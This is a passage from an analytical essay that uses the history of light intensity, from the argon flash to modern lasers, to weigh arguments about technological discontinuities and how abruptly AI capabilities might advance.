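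The next large step may come from Shanghai, where engineers plan to start running a 100-petawatt laser at half power by the end of 2027. If they could focus 50 petawatts as tightly as in the best Korean shot, the intensity would be about 2.6 × 10²⁴ W/cm². That would far exceed the current record, but intensity would still have taken an average of nearly three years to double since 2008.

### Novelty, effort and predictability

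AI Impacts used the case to consider whether new methods tend to cause discontinuities, and the evidence from light is mixed. The argon flash produced the measured jump without any new physics, while the laser made light in an entirely new way and mainly changed the growth rate. The new method removed the limit that temperature had set on intensity, so engineers could keep shortening pulses and improving the focus for decades. AI Impacts writes in its summary that the flash and the laser both caused large jumps, which is less precise than its own result for the laser.

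The argon flash fits the suspicion that jumps come more easily in quantities that few people are trying to improve. The history of the laser fits it less well. According to the Nobel Committee, researchers in the early years chiefly wanted light waves as pure as radio waves. Later physicists did pursue intensity for its own sake, but progress was still uneven, with a long plateau and then a surge after chirped pulse amplification.

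Insiders foresaw some of the gains. Townes recalled that before his group had finished building its laser, it expected to "at least get a lot of power", and AI Impacts notes that fairly simple calculations would have shown this. Forecasts made around 2001 had a mixed record. Tabletop lasers then reached about 10²⁰ W/cm², and Tajima and Mourou correctly expected 10²² in the near future. They expected lasers of that size to level off at 10²³, because there are limits to how much energy per unit area amplifiers can supply and optical parts can withstand. They also proposed using the giant lasers then under construction for fusion research to reach 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ W/cm² within a decade, but twenty-five years later the record is about a thousandth of the lower figure.

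## What the case has been used to argue about AI

The light case has played a small part in the debate over how quickly and abruptly AI will go from roughly human-level to far more capable, a period called takeoff. It has mostly been used as one entry in AI Impacts' count of technological jumps and as one of several examples in Korzekwa's 2022 essay on how major inventions come about.

Two of the best-known people in the debate are Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a fairly gradual takeoff, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects an abrupt one. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises their exchanges. It cites Katja Grace's examples as a group to support the view that technologies usually improve smoothly. It also lists the comparisons each man prefers, and neither list includes light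 or lasers. Christiano's includes the Industrial Revolution, chess engines, computers and ships, while Yudkowsky's includes nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

### How common large jumps are

The argument from base rates has three steps:

1. Some share of past technologies made a large jump.
2. Nobody has shown that AI differs much from other technologies in this respect.
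3. The chance of a large jump in AI is therefore close to that share, until evidence about AI itself changes the estimate.

AI Impacts' view of the first step changed a good deal. In 2018, its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* described the base rate as "extremely low". The group had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress. It also examined eleven arguments that AI would be an exception, including self-improvement and the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, and found none convincing.

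By 2020 AI Impacts had counted many more jumps.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one | Includes the argon flash? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 (53%) | Yes |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 (39%) | Yes |
| Robust, at least 10 years | 20 | 16 of 38 (42%) | No |
| Robust, at least 100 years | 14 | 12 of 38 (32%) | No |

Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common". She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed, but the team later came across many in places where it wasn't particularly looking. More systematic methods also found jumps that do not look remarkable to the naked eye, and she classed these jumps as non-robust. The argon flash is in that class, so it is not counted in the 32%. Without it, the share of trends with any jump would fall from 53% to 50%, and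 the share with a large one from 39% to 37%.

The main objection is that AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is at best an upper bound. Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of the 50, or 24%, had made a big jump. If a third of those proved large and robust on closer study, the rate would be 8%, which Sempere rounded to about 10%. The sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but the measurements are much rougher because they came mostly from reading Wikipedia articles.

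Eight technologies appeared in both samples. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of them, all large and robust, which is close to the one-third share that Sempere assumed, but eight cases are too few to show whether that assumption is right. An AI Impacts researcher replied that some entries on the list, such as robotics, are broad fields containing many technologies, and a broad field has more chances to produce a jump somewhere. The right figure for AI therefore depends partly on whether AI counts as one technology or a whole field. Sempere's adjusted estimate for AI was 30%, which Sempere acknowledged did not come from a principled calculation.

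Another problem with the third step is that the 32% is the chance that a trend jumped at some time in its recorded history, while people who worry about takeoff want to know the chance of a jump around human-level AI. Two of Grace's other figures are more relevant to that question. Trends averaged 0.001 large robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. But those jumps were big enough to make up about 14% of all progress. If human-level AI is just one more level for progress to pass, 14% is a better guide to the chance that a large jump carries AI past it. The 14% is probably still too high for technology in general, because it comes from the same selected trends.

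### Whether a jump signals faster growth

If sudden jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress, an abrupt advance in AI would be a warning of more fast progress. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate, and that in 14 of the 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

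The figure of 14 in 15 is how often a sharp change in growth came with a jump. Someone who has just seen a jump needs to know the reverse, which is how often growth changes after one. Of the 20 trends with any jump, 14 (70%) had a change in growth at the same time as a jump, compared with at most one of the 18 trends without a jump. That is a strong association across trends, but it overstates how likely growth is to change after any one jump, because the 20 trends contained 88 jumps and many of those probably came with no change in growth.

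Part of the association also comes from the way AI Impacts measures jumps. Suppose light intensity had grown at 0.38% a year for centuries and then began to grow smoothly at 72% a year. After one year it would be 1.72 times as high. The natural logarithm of 1.72 is 0.54, and dividing that by the old growth rate of 0.00384 gives 141 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a "large discontinuity" of 140 years, even though growth was smooth. Any sharp acceleration from a very slow trend will produce a discontinuity by this measure.

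In the other case studies, progress sometimes sped up after a large jump and sometimes slowed or stopped. A ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the highest temperature at which materials superconduct, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its trend, but shipbuilders took another forty years to build one that was larger by many measures. After the great Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

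The case gives little reason to think that the jump in light intensity itself led to faster growth. Intensity did grow far faster after the argon flash of 1943 than before, but the later growth came from lasers, which were invented 17 years after the flash and work differently. The flash was a hot source, a kind that hardly improved afterwards. Someone who saw it and predicted rapid gains in intensity would have been right, but largely by luck. A common cause is possible, since war and the expansion of physics research may have encouraged both inventions.

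### Weak first versions and rapid improvement

Korzekwa based a broader argument on four patterns he noticed while working on the case studies of the laser and other inventions. The history of light contains an example of each. If AI follows the same patterns, he expects the developments in the last column.

| Pattern | Example from light | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| The first version has little practical value | The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph | New abilities first appear in systems that are generally poor |
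| Improvement then speeds up | Laser intensity doubled about every six months for over 15 years | A weak early system soon leads to a more valuable or dangerous one |
| Lesser-known advances come shortly before | Discharge lamps and the argon flash preceded the laser | Progress before an important new method is more likely to be accelerating than stagnant |
| Experts disagree until the invention works | Few people in the race expected the winning laser design to succeed | Researchers dispute which methods are feasible until someone demonstrates one |

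Korzekwa presented these patterns as claims to discuss and did not test them statistically. He thought there was roughly a 50% chance that at least one was mostly wrong. He also named computer hardware as a clear exception to the second pattern, because it kept improving at a remarkably steady rate while its underlying technology changed several times. The third pattern might only reflect that technology as a whole was speeding up between about 1700 and 1950, so that any invention from the period would have followed unusually fast progress.

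The light data support the second pattern well, even after some correction. Korzekwa gave a doubling time of about ten years between 1800 and 1945. Intensity rose from magnesium's upper limit of 730 W/cm² in 1808 to the flash's 600,000 W/cm² in 1943, which is nearly ten doublings in 135 years, or one about every fourteen years. Both rates are far slower than the growth that followed the laser.

Whether the case supports the first pattern depends on what "poor" means. The first laser had little practical use, but its light may well have been the most intense anyone had made. An early AI system could likewise be unreliable at most tasks and still set a record in one ability that matters.

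### Lasers compared with nuclear weapons

Korzekwa's essay also appeared on LessWrong, where readers questioned whether inventions like the laser were the right comparison for AI. One reader objected that the examples came mainly from a project that looked for sudden jumps in progress, so they left out important technologies that developed gradually, such as guns and mobile phones. The same reader suggested that AI might resemble large ships and buildings more than lasers, because developers might reach advanced AI by scaling up existing systems.

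Korzekwa mostly agreed with the first objection and accepted that AI might have no clear "first version". He took the second seriously but doubted that AI would follow the history of buildings, where record heights often had little to do with what engineers could build. The AI abilities that people worry about are much more valuable than height, so developers would be less likely to leave them unused. He added that valuable technologies do sometimes sit idle, as penicillin did for about a decade.

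Korzekwa and another reader disagreed more sharply about nuclear weapons. Korzekwa had described them as the clearest exception to the rule that first versions are poor, and had suggested that without the pressure of war, scientists would probably have built a test device that was useless as a weapon. The reader replied that physics had made the first bomb powerful, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Even Little Boy, the crude bomb dropped on Hiroshima, was far more powerful than any conventional explosive.

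Korzekwa answered by comparing Little Boy with the laser. In his view, the laser's basic advantage over other light sources was at least as great as that of nuclear weapons over chemical explosives, and the first useful laser was about as simple as Little Boy. Yet the very first laser was of limited use. He attributed the difference to the cost of trying again. Maiman and his rivals could build a weak laser cheaply and improve it later, while Little Boy contained about a billion dollars' worth of uranium, so its designers had a strong incentive to make the first one work as a weapon.

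That explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases that differ in other ways. A crude bomb can be devastating because it works by destroying itself and its target, while most uses of a laser need a controlled and reliable beam. The explanation also doesn't lead to a clear prediction about AI. Developers can test ideas cheaply on small models, as laser builders could, but the largest training runs are so expensive that developers have reason to get a useful system the first time. Korzekwa's own expectations include the possibility that a state spending billions would produce a first version that was already a global danger.

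The same reader made the more basic complaint that someone free to choose the metric, period and starting point can make any history look smooth. Even a sudden takeoff would consist of many small improvements on close inspection, so a historian could later describe it as gradual. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* similarly asked whether progress in ships was "continuous" from the perspective of the Aztecs.

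The light case illustrates the complaint, because AI Impacts' choice of trend decided whether the laser could count as a jump. The complaint applies less to the project as a whole, since AI Impacts fixed a threshold and a method and found jumps with them. For example, nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per weight of explosive equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. The complaint applies more to Korzekwa's patterns, because he set no rule for which device counts as the first version or how much progress counts as rapid.

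### Smooth progress where people try hardest

Christiano argues that the usefulness of AI will improve fairly smoothly because developers are working hard to improve it. If a small change could make a product ten times better, someone would probably have made it already. Sudden changes are more likely in qualities that nobody is trying to improve. He uses this to answer Yudkowsky's comparison with human evolution. Natural selection was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, he argues, so a fairly small change could produce a huge gain in humans.

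AI Impacts gives an example of why a product's value for money might change smoothly even when its technical performance jumps. Suppose guns fire at 100 metres per second and would become a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. When they succeeded, speed would jump, but buyers would pay so much more that value for money would hardly change. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, because they gave far more energy per kilogram than other explosives but were not clearly cheaper for the same effect.

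On this argument, light is a poor guide to AI because hardly anyone before 1960 was trying to maximise its intensity. Christiano's view allows for jumps in such cases, so the argon flash gives no reason to expect one in the usefulness of AI. The project's totals give this argument some support. The 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the six that measured a product's performance at its main task averaged 0.3. Grace warned that features may be easier to measure, which would make jumps in them easier to find.

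Two things weaken the argument. After the laser, many physicists did try to increase intensity, and progress still came in bursts with a long plateau between them. Yudkowsky also doubts that the quality that improves smoothly will be the one that matters. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 produces a minor research paper, while going from 66 to 200 at the same growth rate transforms society.

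A sudden rise in effort can also produce a jump. The Manhattan Project, which produced the argon flash, abruptly spent enormous sums on explosives research. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimated that a similar secret programme for AI would cost about $1 trillion, roughly 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. Even then, it would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, because AI developers were increasing their use of computing power so quickly.

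### Counting years when progress is fast

That result shows a problem with applying AI Impacts' threshold to AI. A jump has to be worth at least ten years of earlier progress, which is much more in a fast field than in a slow one.

| Trend | Usual growth | Lead over the trend needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Light intensity, 424 BC–1936 | 0.38% a year | about 4% |
| Light intensity, 1943–2008 | 80% a year | about 360-fold |
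| Light intensity, 2008–2021 | doubling every five years | fourfold |
| AI benchmark index (assumed for illustration) | 14 points a year | 140 points |

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. If the best score on such an index rises by 14 points a year and a new model beats the record by five points, the gain equals about four months of progress. Subtracting the time since the previous record makes the jump even smaller.

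A ten-year jump would need about 140 points. A model that delivered two years of gains overnight, or 28 points, would not count even as a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition, although it would give governments and rival companies almost no time to react.

The project found no ten-year jumps in its two AI trends, but this is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is gradual in any sense that matters for safety. Grace put AlexNet, the image-recognition system that drew many researchers to neural networks in 2012, only a few years ahead of a very short trend. In chess, an advance in 2008 equal to about four years of progress was large enough to stand out.

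Christiano's own test compares economic doubling times instead of counting years ahead of the trend. He predicts that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so the four-year doubling would be a warning that much faster growth was coming.

From magnesium to the mercury lamp, light intensity doubled about every 30 years on average, and then it rose 45-fold in at most seven years. The records show no period of intermediate growth that would have warned of this jump, though better records of arc lamps might reveal one. Christiano's prediction concerns world output, which combines thousands of technologies, so a sudden change in one that few people cared about is not a counterexample.
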